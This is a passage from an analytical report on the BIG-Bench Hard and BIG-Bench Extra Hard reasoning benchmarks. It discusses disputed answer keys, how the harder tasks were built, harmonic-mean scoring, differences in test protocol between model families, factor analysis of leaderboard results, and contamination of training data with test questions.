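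The only options are "yes" and "no", and the key for that story is "yes". A different panel might have produced the opposite key. If 60% of all people would answer "yes", a new group of 25 would still have a majority for "no" about 15% of the time. MoCa marks a story as ambiguous if the gap between the two answers is at most 20 percentage points, which with 25 people means a split of 15 to 10 or closer. Of the 144 stories, 46 (32%) are ambiguous by this measure. The share in BBH may differ because the two sets only partly overlap.

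Disagreement also complicates the comparison with human raters. Bowman and Dahl point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that people usually report their own judgement, while a model can learn to predict the most common judgement. On a story that divides people 60 to 40, a person who answers honestly has a 60% chance of matching the key. A model that always predicted the majority answer would match it every time and appear "superhuman" without understanding causes any better.

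Gemini did not come close to that. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* tested it on 142 of the MoCa stories, with "ambiguous" as a third possible answer. Gemini got only one of the 45 ambiguous stories right. Where people leaned clearly one way, it got 38 of the 48 "yes" stories and 25 of the 49 "no" stories right. It was therefore right on 65% of these stories, about the same as its score on the BBH task.

Close splits therefore can't fully explain Gemini's low score. Gemini scored 79% on "yes" stories but 51% on "no" stories, which also suggests that it consistently differed from people by finding causes where most of them did not. However, a split of 16 to 9 already counted as clear, and an individual would match the majority on such a story only 64% of the time. Gemini may not have been much worse than one person giving their own opinion, although the question asked about people in general.

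Psychologists have found that people more readily call an action a cause if it is unusual or breaks a rule. In another MoCa story, a computer deletes emails when two people are logged in at once. Alice is allowed to log in that morning and Zoe is not, but both do. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* explains that people tend to blame Zoe and not Alice, and criticises Gemini for calling Alice a cause. Yet the paper gives "yes" as the correct answer to whether Alice caused the deletion, which would make Gemini right. Either the explanation or the printed answer must be wrong, so mistakes can get into a causal key even when researchers are examining it closely.

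### Movie recommendation: similar or well liked?

The movie task asks for a film similar to four others, but its answer key comes from ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the task's creators built each question from eight films, of which a fairly large number of viewers had liked five and disliked three. Four of the liked films went into the question, the fifth became the correct answer, and the three disliked films became the wrong answers.

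This measures shared taste rather than similarity. If the four films are crime thrillers, and the options include a mediocre crime thriller and a much-loved animated film, the thriller is more similar, but the same viewers are more likely to have liked the animated film. A model that answers the question as written would then choose the thriller and be marked wrong. A model might also do well by ignoring the four films and choosing the most popular option. At least one question also mistakenly splits a film title into two options.

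Gemini's 66.4% continues the pattern of the 2023 comparison, in which weak and strong models scored about the same on this task. The plateau could come from an answer key that doesn't match the question, or from a real limit on how well anyone can predict taste from four films. The answers aren't arbitrary, though, since OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84% on the replacement task, which also uses liked and disliked films but asks directly which set a large group would like.

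Researchers could look for faulty answer keys by comparing the models' wrong answers. If strong models keep choosing the same film instead of the one in the key, and people asked which film is most similar choose it too, the key is probably wrong. If the wrong answers are scattered across the options, the models are more likely to be guessing.

### Translation errors: finding and naming the mistake

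In the translation task, a model receives a German sentence with an English translation and must classify the error in the translation. It can find the error and still choose the wrong category because two seem to fit.

There is much less evidence about this key than about the other three. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of faulty labels in other benchmarks, points out that when researchers insert an error deliberately, the key records that error even if a reader would find something else more important. If BBH's translations were made that way, a sentence might also contain an accidental mistake that is more noticeable than the deliberate one.

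Bilingual readers could settle this fairly easily by marking the error in each translation and then choosing a category. If they marked the same words but chose different categories, the categories would need clearer definitions. If they agreed on both and a model's answer differed, the model would have misread the sentence or the instructions.

### Dyck languages: a sound key and a strict format

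The rules of Dyck languages are unambiguous. A solver reads the sequence from left to right and keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. In `( < < > [ (`, the `>` closes the second `<`, which leaves `( < [ (` open. The solver then closes these in reverse order, so the answer is `) ] > )`.

A short program can check every answer in the key, so Gemini's 65.2% can't be due to subjective judgments about which answers are right. The task is hard partly because one wrong bracket makes the whole answer wrong. If an answer needs four brackets and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it would complete only 66% of the sequences. Word sorting, where Gemini scored 84.8%, also requires a whole list in the right order. Object counting and multistep arithmetic need only a single number, and Gemini scored 97.6% and 99.6% on them.

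The scoring rules may have lowered the result too. The program described in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* allows for a few differences in format, but it has no rule for missing spaces between brackets. If the key has spaces, the program would mark `)]>)` wrong. It also ignores brackets at the beginning and end of an answer, which is harmless when the answer is a letter in brackets. Here the brackets are the answer, so the program might accept an answer with an extra bracket at the end. Rescoring the saved replies with a program that removes spaces and compares only the brackets would show how many of Gemini's 87 errors were real.

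### Poor judgement or a poor measure?

A model can score low on a judgement task for two main reasons. It may fail to predict how people read a sentence or assign blame, or the answer key may count reasonable answers as wrong, in which case a better model would gain little. Both can be true of the same task, and an average score doesn't show how much each contributes.

Fresh human judgements would help test whether the answer keys are sound. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a suitable procedure in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people compared each original label with the algorithm's suggestion. The researchers counted the original as an error if fewer than three people supported it. They also recorded whether the majority preferred the suggested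 label, accepted both or rejected both, or whether there was no majority. These records help separate wrong labels that can be corrected from questions that have no single correct answer because people disagree about them.

For BBH, five people would be too few to measure a close split, so a larger panel should judge every question, not only the suspicious ones. Researchers could then score models separately on questions where nearly everyone agrees with the key and questions where people are divided. A model that fails on the questions where people agree is poor at matching human judgement. If it fails only on the divided questions, or on those where the new panel rejects the key, the test is at fault.

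Disambiguation seems to be mostly a faulty measure, because Gemini did well on pronouns with one clear reference. Low scores on causal judgement seem to reflect both a faulty measure and real difficulty. In movie recommendation, the question and answer key clearly don't match, but nobody has measured how much this lowers scores.

Causal questions also allow a more informative test than choosing "yes" or "no". A model could estimate what percentage of people would give each answer, and researchers could compare that with the actual split. For the motion detector story, the current key would treat estimates of 58% "yes" and 95% "yes" as the same correct answer, although the first is much closer to the panel's 60%.

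## Does the success carry over to harder versions of the same tasks?

In early 2025, success on BBH mostly did not carry over. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 85.2% on the original BBH tasks but got 23.9% of the questions right on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which replaces each task with a harder one. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. In 2026, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, scored 74.4% on BBEH. The early drop looks worse than it was, because each BBEH task was made harder until two strong models of the time scored below 70% on it.

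### Why BBH needed a replacement

By early 2025 leading models had passed 90% on BBH, which left little room to tell them apart. "BIG-Bench Extra Hard" also lists faults that would matter even if scores were lower. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two options, so guessing gets about half the answers right on those tasks. Some tasks have shortcuts, such as counting drawing commands instead of working out the shape. The questions average about 700 characters, or roughly 120 words, and most need only a few steps of reasoning. A model could therefore do very well on BBH without being able to find a fact in a long text or carry out a plan with dozens of steps.

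BBEH keeps the 23-task structure. Each task has 200 questions, except disambiguation, which has 120, so the total is 4,520. A mini version has 20 questions from each task.

### Making a task harder

The creators tested each new task on two reference models from Google's Gemini family, one general-purpose and one trained for reasoning. If either model scored 70% or more, they made the task harder or replaced it, then tested again.

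Making the Boolean expressions task harder took more than one attempt. Longer formulas weren't enough, because the formulas are also valid Python and a model got around the extra length by writing a single line of code. The final version replaces many of the True and False values with statements that the model has to judge for itself. For instance, `not (the capital of Canada is Toronto)` is true, but Python can't evaluate it.

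This method biases the results against the reference models and probably against closely related models, which are likely to share their weaknesses. A model from another family might do better on the same questions without being better at reasoning in general. The method also doesn't show why a reference model failed. An unclear instruction or a reply cut off by the length limit would lower the score just as a hard problem would.

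The fall from 85% to 24% shows that success on BBH has limits, but the bias also prevents it from showing how often that success carries over to harder versions of the tasks. If the researchers tried a harder version and the reference models coped with it, they left that version out of BBEH.

### The easiest tasks became the hardest

The table pairs each BBH task with its replacement. It gives the percentage scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the original and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the replacement. The scores come from different models, but the two did about equally well on BBEH overall, with 23.9% for Gemini and 22.3% for GPT-4o.

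| BBH task | BBEH replacement | Gemini, original | GPT-4o, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about colored objects | Follow a changing collection of objects with many properties | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| Temporal sequences | Find a meeting time that suits several calendars | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Penguins in a table | Repair a damaged table, then calculate from it | 98.6 | 0.5 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculate with newly defined operations | 99.6 | 5.5 |
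| Object counting | Count items in very long lists | 97.6 | 6.5 |
| Hyperbaton | Infer an invented adjective order from examples | 94.8 | 7.5 |
| Dyck languages | Find the first mistake in a worked solution | 65.2 | 8.0 |
| Navigate | Keep track of places and moves on a map | 97.6 | 14.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow many more swaps | 100.0 | 14.0 |
| Web of lies | Judge three people, some of them undecidable | 94.8 | 14.5 |
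| Salient translation error detection | Solve puzzles about unfamiliar languages | 62.8 | 15.5 |
| Word sorting | Sort by a changed alphabet or check a worked solution | 84.8 | 22.0 |
| Boolean expressions | Evaluate formulas that contain factual statements | 97.6 | 22.5 |
| Geometric shapes | Name shapes with broken or crossing lines | 73.6 | 22.5 |
| Ruin names | Pick the funniest caption for a cartoon | 81.2 | 23.0 |
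| Sports understanding | Answer detailed questions about sport | 89.6 | 25.0 |
| Logical deduction | Solve longer puzzles with many clues | 88.0 | 32.0 |
| Snarks | Judge whether each of three replies is sarcastic | 86.0 | 38.5 |
| Formal fallacies | Reason from rules that can conflict | 87.6 | 41.0 |
| Date understanding | Calculate with dates and times | 92.0 | 45.5 |
| Disambiguation QA | Resolve pronouns in new sentences | 42.0 | 51.7 |
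| Causal judgement | Judge causes, with "ambiguous" as an option | 65.2 | 54.0 |
| Movie recommendation | Pick the set of films a large group would like | 66.4 | 61.0 |

The ranking of tasks by difficulty almost reversed. GPT-4o averaged 8.5% on the replacements for the ten tasks where Gemini had scored above 94%, and 33.8% on the replacements for the other 13. Its three best results were on the replacements for the tasks about films, causes and pronouns, which had been among Gemini's five worst.

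The likely reason is that a task with a fixed procedure is easy to make harder, since a writer can add steps, distractions or new rules and still compute the answer. Writers can't make the humour of a cartoon caption harder to judge in the same way, and a question on which human judges disagree is no use as a test item. So BBEH's difficulty comes mostly from its procedural tasks, and a low overall score is weak evidence of whether a model has become better or worse at judgement.

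### An average that favours even performance

For the full suite, BBEH's creators recommend an adjusted harmonic mean. If a₁ to aₙ are a model's percentage scores on n tasks, the adjusted harmonic mean is

H = n / [ 1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(aₙ + 1) ]

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a score is 0. The metric is meant to keep excellent results on some tasks from hiding failure on others.

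Suppose model A scores 30% and 20% on two tasks, and model B scores 80% and 2%. Their ordinary means are 25% and 41%, so B is ahead. Their adjusted harmonic means are:

- A: 2 / (1/31 + 1/21) = 25.0
- B: 2 / (1/81 + 1/3) = 5.8

Now A is far ahead. Raising B's better score from 80% to 100% would leave its harmonic mean at 5.8 after rounding, while raising its worse score from 2% to 4% would bring the mean to 9.4.

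The same reversal happens with real models. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), a study of reasoning represented inside a model, tested five open models on BBEH. GPT-OSS-20B had a higher plain accuracy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (19.1% versus 17.2%) but a lower harmonic mean (4.0 versus 5.5). Both measures are valid, but plain accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, while the harmonic mean depends heavily on whether the model fails any kind of question completely.

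The harmonic mean becomes erratic when scores are near zero. The *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page of Inspect Evals, an open collection of programs for testing models, lists an August 2025 rerun of GPT-4o beside the original figures. GPT-4o got 36 fewer questions right in the rerun, and its ordinary average over tasks fell from 22.8% to 22.1%, but its harmonic mean rose from 6.0 to 7.9.

Four answers account for that rise. GPT-4o went from none to two correct on object properties (which replaces colored objects), from none to one on temporal sequences, and from one to two on damaged tables. With everything else unchanged, those four answers out of 4,520 would have raised the harmonic mean from 6.0 to 8.2. Luck alone can easily produce such a change, because a model that averages 0.5% on a task would still get none of 200 questions right about 37% of the time.

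The problem would be worse on the mini version, where a single correct answer raises a task's score from 0% to 5%, which is presumably why the creators recommend ordinary accuracy there. The harmonic mean is much steadier for models that score well above zero on every task.

### The results of early 2025

The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a harmonic mean score of 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had one of 44.8%. The best ordinary averages over questions for general-purpose and reasoning models were 23.9% and 54.2%, respectively. Both sets of figures are cited because the first version of the paper led with harmonic means and a later one led with ordinary averages.

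The reasoning model's lead is more than fourfold on the harmonic mean and a little over twofold on the other measure. Most of the difference between these two ratios comes from tasks on which general-purpose models got almost nothing right. GPT-4o's three worst tasks make up 70% of the sum in the denominator of its harmonic mean, so the other 20 tasks have little influence on the result.

Reasoning models had the largest advantage over general-purpose models on counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms. On object counting, DeepSeek R1 scored 76.5% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. On web of lies, o3-mini scored 43% across the two kinds of question combined, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. The advantage was smallest on humour, sarcasm, common sense and causation.

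Flan-PaLM's gains from writing out its steps on BBH followed a similar pattern, possibly because a question about humour has few intermediate results to write down. Training could also matter, since developers can automatically reward a model for a correct sum but not for good judgement about humour. The BBEH scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Disputed answer keys are already a problem on some BBH tasks and could also limit the gains on judgement tasks. So a small gain on a judgement task is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than a small gain on arithmetic.

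### Scores in 2026

Gemma 4 31B appears to have the highest published BBEH score, 74.4%, reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). This is an ordinary average over questions, so the comparable score from early 2025 is o3-mini's 54.2%. The *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page of LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks Gemma first with 74.4% and also gives the best earlier scores as 9.8% to 44.8%, but those are harmonic means and aren't comparable with Gemma's score.

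| Model | Parameters | BBEH, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active at a time | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4 |

The smallest Gemma 4 model did slightly better than a Gemma 3 model more than ten times its size, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model nearly matched o3-mini. But the Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Gemma 3 27B ran without a thinking mode, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. Some of the 55-point rise from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B must come from that difference, but the published scores don't show how much.

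Memorised questions probably don't explain most of the gain. Gemma 4's pretraining data stops in January 2025, a month before BBEH came out, and Google DeepMind filtered benchmark questions out of it. Some overlap is still possible, because a few BBEH tasks reuse older material, such as the MoCa stories about causes, and the later stages of training could have used newer text.

Stronger models would probably score higher. In June 2026 Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Arena measures preference rather than reasoning, but at least one of the 42 models above Gemma would probably beat it on BBEH. Their developers don't seem to publish BBEH results, so 74.4% is best read as a lower bound on what models could do in late 2026.

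It is also unclear which tasks Gemma 4 31B still gets wrong, because Google DeepMind gives no scores by task. The tasks about captions, sarcasm, causes, pronouns and films make up 920 of the 4,520 questions, and GPT-4o got 45% of those right. If Gemma 4 31B did no better on them, it must have got about 82% of the rest right, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. On that assumption, models now largely succeed at the procedural tasks that originally made BBEH hard.

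BBEH is still useful for testing smaller models. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of five tests of whether an 8-billion-parameter model keeps its general abilities after training in a narrow subject. The model often didn't keep them, and after one kind of training on translation, its average over the five tests fell from 42.2% to 6.9%.

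### The same skill or a new one?

BBEH was designed to test similar skills at greater difficulty, but many of its tasks also require something new. The Boolean expressions task now requires knowledge of capital cities. The hyperbaton task, which originally tested knowledge of English adjective order, now tests whether a model can learn a different order from examples. In the Dyck languages task, the model now checks someone else's working instead of closing the brackets itself. A model could therefore do perfectly on an original task without any practice in what its replacement tests.

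For some tasks, a simple calculation shows whether extra length could explain the drop. If a model answers a share a of the original questions correctly, and the new ones take k times as many steps with the same error rate per step, it should answer about aᵏ of them correctly. Gemini got 99.6% on multistep arithmetic, so it should still get about 92% on problems 20 times as long. GPT-4o got only 5.5% on the replacement task. Either GPT-4o was much less reliable on the original, or errors become more frequent as the text grows, or the newly defined operations are difficult in themselves. Of these, the new operations seem the most likely to measure something that BBH never tested.

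Models also face the new demand of finishing their answers. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports how often a program could not find a final answer in each model's replies. The last column is accuracy divided by the share of replies in which the program found a final answer.

| Model | Accuracy, % | No answer found, % | Median reply, characters | Accuracy on readable replies, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
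| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 42.9 | 2,076 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3 | 4.3 | 2,091 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.2 | 34.9 | 7,458 | 26 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 20.2 | 49.6 | 17,043 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.1 | 58.3 | 19,316 | 46 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, narrowly ranks first on plain accuracy. When only readable replies count, it falls to fourth, and GPT-OSS gets more than twice as large a share right. That column overstates the reasoning models' accuracy, because they probably finished the easier questions more often. Still, more than half of GPT-OSS's replies scored zero because they were unreadable, which may have little to do with logic. The long replies suggest that many hit an output limit, though this can't fully explain the unreadable replies from Llama 3.1 8B, whose replies were short.

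GPT-OSS solved 19.1% of the questions on a single attempt, and only 20.8% at least once when given eight attempts at each. It therefore failed on largely the same questions every time, which would happen if those questions always took more space than it had.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. For Boolean expressions, researchers could write four sets of questions: short and long formulas with True and False, and short and long formulas with factual statements. If scores fell only when the formulas got longer, the models' skill with short formulas would not be carrying over to long ones. If scores fell even on short formulas once they contained factual statements, the models would either lack the knowledge or have trouble combining it with logic.

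Researchers may also be able to predict how models would do on harder tasks without building those tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that writing and checking new questions takes too long to keep up with new models. Its researchers instead examined models' correct written answers to easy questions. In the most successful method, a language model compared two models' answers to the same question. This method predicted performance on harder tasks with less than a fifth of the error of predictions from benchmark accuracy. Two models that score 100% on BBH's tracking task may thus still differ visibly in their written answers, for example if one keeps a tidy record of the swaps and the other corrects itself halfway through.

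## How can the scores of different model families be compared?

BBH scores from different model families are comparable only if the models were tested in the same way, which is rarely true of published scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported 85.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given no solved examples. In 2026, DeepSeek reported 87.5% for a model given three. The examples alone could account for the 2.3-point gap, so it doesn't show which model reasons better. The Open LLM Leaderboard tested thousands of models the same way, but always with three examples, so its results don't measure zero-shot performance.

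### The choices behind a single number

Anyone who runs BBH must make at least seven choices, most of which can move the average by several points or completely change the score on one task.

| Choice | Common alternatives | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | None or three | Examples show the expected form of answer and unwritten conventions |
| Written steps | Direct or step-by-step answers | Flan-PaLM 540B averaged 57.8% with direct answers and 65.8% with steps |
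| Reading the answer | Answer extraction or option-probability scoring | An unreadable reply counts as wrong under extraction, but option-probability scoring always produces an option |
| Subsets | All 27, or only some | Guessing averages about 26% on all 27 and 29% on the leaderboard's 24 |
| Averaging | By task, subset or question, with or without correction for guessing | Logical deduction and tracking make up 9% of an average over tasks but 22% of one over subsets |
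| System message | Empty, or with standing instructions | Orca-2-13B scored 10.8% or 50.8% on formal fallacies |
| Type of model | Base or instruction-tuned | T5-LM averaged 27.0% and its tuned version, Flan-T5, 37.1% |

The label "3-shot" specifies only the number of examples in the prompt. The *BBH* test in EvalScope, an open tool for testing models, by default puts three examples with written reasoning before each question and then asks the model to think step by step. The Open LLM Leaderboard also used three examples but did not let the model write anything before answering.

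Worked examples make up most of the text in EvalScope's BBH prompts, which average 3,307 characters, while a BBH question has about 700. Setting the number of examples to zero keeps the instruction to show reasoning steps, so the result is a zero-shot score for step-by-step answers.

Even "multiple choice only" is ambiguous. EvalScope counts 17 subsets as multiple choice and 10 as free answer, because it treats yes-or-no tasks such as navigate as free answer. The 2023 comparison used a count of 23 multiple-choice subsets.

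### What developers report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives BBH scores for three DeepSeek base models, which have had no instruction tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87.6%, the smaller V4-Flash 86.9% and the much larger V4-Pro 87.5%. Each prompt included three examples, and answers had to match the key exactly. DeepSeek tested all three models in its own framework with the same settings, so their scores can be compared with one another.

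Comparing them with another company's models is harder. The results table doesn't show whether the three examples contained written reasoning, or whether the average is over tasks, subsets or questions. The Gemini run also differs because Gemini 2.0 Flash is a tuned model and was prompted to reason step by step without examples.

Some of the differences within DeepSeek's table are also too small to interpret. The company treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties, which would put V4-Flash behind the other two models. But two equally able models that scored about 87% on separate sets of 6,511 questions could easily differ by 1.2 points by chance. The models in the table answered the same questions, which usually narrows that margin, but we would need their individual answers to calculate by how much.

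BBH no longer separates these models well. V4-Pro beat V4-Flash by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and by 5 points on the harder version of MMLU, but by only 0.6 points on BBH. The two might be equally good at the kind of reasoning BBH requires, or most of the remaining errors might come from questions with doubtful answer keys.

Websites that collect benchmark scores tend to omit available testing details. LLM Stats' *BBH* ranks Alibaba's Qwen3 235B first of 11 models with 88.9%, while LM Market Cap ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of 40 with 93.1%. Neither gives a testing protocol beside the leading score. LLM Reference records protocols but ranks scores from different protocols together. For example, it places Qwen-72B, which scored 67.7% in Alibaba's own three-example test, one position above a Llama-based model whose score comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

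### Models that tie with examples and differ without them

A model's few-shot score can predict its zero-shot score very poorly, especially for base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, tests several base models on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, both with one solved example and with none, though it doesn't include BBH. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

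| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | close to 0 |

The first three models score almost the same when the prompt includes an example, but their scores are 26 points apart when it doesn't. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86.9% on BBH with three examples, but near zero on all of Yandex's zero-shot reasoning tests under every setting the team tried.

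In the test without an example, Yandex also sampled the models' answers at random, whereas in the one-example test it used their most probable output. A base model may also continue the text of a problem instead of solving it, and would then score near zero however well it can reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's result therefore shows that its 86.9% on BBH doesn't predict how it would do without examples, but not that it can't reason.

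### One test for thousands of models

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard because its staff had mostly failed to reproduce the scores in papers. It blames this on missing code, and on settings that developers had tuned to favour their own models. Scores were still disputed after Hugging Face began running the tests itself. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes users' surprise that Meta's LLaMA model, then ranked first, scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper.

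The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran from June 2024 to March 2025 and included BBH. Its documentation specifies three examples in the prompt for every BBH subset and lists 24 of the 27 subsets. The list includes the translation error detection subset, although Kearns found that some models had no results for it.

The same run can produce two quite different BBH scores. In the discussion *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, the leaderboard's staff explained that they correct scores for guessing only when they display them, so people who run lm-eval-harness themselves get uncorrected scores. A model that scores 60% on each of the 24 subsets would average 60 before correction and about 40 on the leaderboard.

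The correction also relies on every question in a subset having the same number of options. As ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, about 17% of the questions in that benchmark have fewer options than the leaderboard assumed. BBH has a milder version of this problem. The leaderboard assumes six options for date understanding, but if every question had five, random guessing would get a corrected score of 0.04 instead of 0.

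Scoring all models the same way can still favour some families. In the leaderboard's first version, the program stopped reading answers to a set of arithmetic problems at the first colon, which cut off models that wrote longer answers. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on those problems but did well on harder mathematics once the second version removed the fault. Scoring BBH by option probabilities avoids this problem but disadvantages models that rely on written reasoning.

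Within these limits, the leaderboard is a good way to compare open models when they have to answer directly after three examples. Its code and individual results are public, and developers couldn't withdraw a bad score after submitting a model.

### How much does one task reveal about another?

Kearns used the leaderboard's data to investigate which abilities underlie BBH scores. He excluded 181 models with incomplete results and analyzed the remaining 4,395 on 19 tasks. These models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

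Models that did well on one task usually did well on others. Kearns ranked the models on each task and calculated how closely the rankings agreed for each pair of tasks, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.64. It was 0.93 for penguins in a table and colored objects, which both involve looking up properties in a list. It was only 0.11 for sports understanding and web of lies, so a model's rank on the sports questions was almost no help in predicting how well it could follow a chain of claims.

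Some of the agreement arises because larger models tend to do better on everything. To allow for this, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score on a task from its number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the chance rate, which is the floor because even a very small model can guess. The score rises from there in an S-shape and levels off towards 100%. β is the logarithm of the size at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α determines how steeply the curve rises.

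If a two-option task has its halfway point at 10 billion parameters and α = 1, the curve predicts 54.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 75% for one with 10 billion and 93.8% for one with 70 billion. A straight line would eventually predict scores below chance or above 100%.

The earlier figures for how much size explains, from 52% on ruin names down to 12% on web of lies, come from this curve. Kearns then subtracted each predicted score from the actual one and compared the tasks again using the differences. The average agreement between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but even among models of the same size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

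However, many of the 4,395 models are modified copies of the same few base models, so they are not independent cases. Hugging Face mentions some that had been through more than 20 rounds of further training or merging. Related models probably share strengths and weaknesses, which could raise or lower the agreement between tasks.

### One ability or several?

Kearns next used factor analysis, a method psychologists use to find a few hidden abilities that could explain scores on many tests. The simplest version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. A version that used the S-shaped curve and took account of model size produced three main factors instead:

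- The largest, with 41% of the shared variation, was most closely linked to tasks such as object counting, penguins in a table and Boolean expressions.
- Another, with 36%, was strongest in snarks, ruin names and causal judgement, and also contributed to logical deduction and formal fallacies.
- The smallest of the three, with 14%, was linked to tracking shuffled objects and temporal sequences, and appeared mostly in the largest models.

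Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But in the thesis's own results, the curve also produced three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, when it was used without any information about size, so the change seems to come from allowing for guessing and for scores that level off near 100%. Including size did give a better balance between accuracy and simplicity, by two standard measures.

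Because tracking and temporal sequences form a separate factor, relying on a single BBH average can be misleading. They are only 2 of the 23 tasks, so a model could be much worse than another at following several steps and still match its average by scoring slightly better on other tasks. The two models could then behave very differently when asked to keep a schedule up to date.

That factor may partly reflect how the leaderboard tested the models, which couldn't write down intermediate results. Doing so matters a great deal in tracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash was able to write them down and made almost no mistakes on either task. If all models scored near 100%, there would be almost no variation for a factor to explain. Kearns's chance rate for tracking, which is too low for the smaller games, may also have affected the result.

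The evidence that these factors predict performance on other tasks is modest. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the stronger 20% would score on the hidden task. This worked better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Both methods predicted scores much better than model size alone.

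### Have the models seen the questions before?

BBH's questions and answers have been public since 2022, so they can end up in a model's training data. This contamination can raise one family's scores more than another's, even under identical test conditions.

BIG-Bench's files contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove those files from their training data. This works only if developers filter for the string and every copy still has it. Web pages that discuss a few of the questions and datasets of reformatted questions would normally not include it.

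Developers can also search for the questions themselves. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, looked for passages of at least eight tokens that occurred both in a test question and in the training data. In the method that worked best overall, a question's contamination score is the share of its tokens covered by the longest such passage. Questions above a chosen threshold count as contaminated and the rest as clean. The estimated benefit is then

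estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on clean questions

They applied this to seven models, four from Meta's first LLaMA family and three from the Pythia family, on 13 benchmarks. BBH was one of the few benchmarks where every model showed a statistically significant gain. The largest LLaMA model gained about 25 points on BBH.

Meta used a similar method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and got even larger figures. It marked 95% of BBH as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 26, 36 and 41 points for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A month earlier, Hugging Face had included BBH in its new leaderboard, partly because it believed the tests it chose were generally free of contamination.

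Llama 3's estimated gain of 41 points from contamination could instead reflect a difference in difficulty between the clean and contaminated questions. If 95% of BBH is contaminated, only about 326 questions are clean, little more than one subset. Suppose a model scored 40% on those questions because most came from a hard task, and 80% on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 78%, so its estimated gain would be 38 points, even if it had never seen any of the questions.

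The thresholds make this a serious possibility. Singh and colleagues found that the best threshold for BBH was about 5% of a question's tokens. In a 160-token question, that is eight tokens in a row, which could be a stock phrase. Tasks written in everyday English would produce such matches far more often than tasks made of brackets or sums, and models in 2023 were generally bad at bracket and sum tasks.

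The Pythia results also suggest that something other than memorised BBH questions is involved. Pythia's training data, the Pile, dates from 2020, before BIG-Bench came out, so the models can't have seen the benchmark's own files, though they might have seen older texts that some tasks reuse. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show only a correlation. Comparing contaminated and clean questions within each task would remove most of the differences in difficulty.

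Test material can also enter a model through instruction tuning. Hugging Face found that some tuning sets included questions from two benchmarks in the leaderboard's first version. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes one precaution, removing benchmark tasks by name from tuning sets such as OpenOrca.

Removing the exact test questions from training data may not be enough to make scores comparable. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), training GPT-2 Large on material similar to the test often helped as much as training on the test itself. On BBH, Hindsight training on other questions from the same tasks greatly improved Flan-T5-large's scores. If one developer's tuning data includes such tasks and another's doesn't, a search for copied questions could miss the difference.

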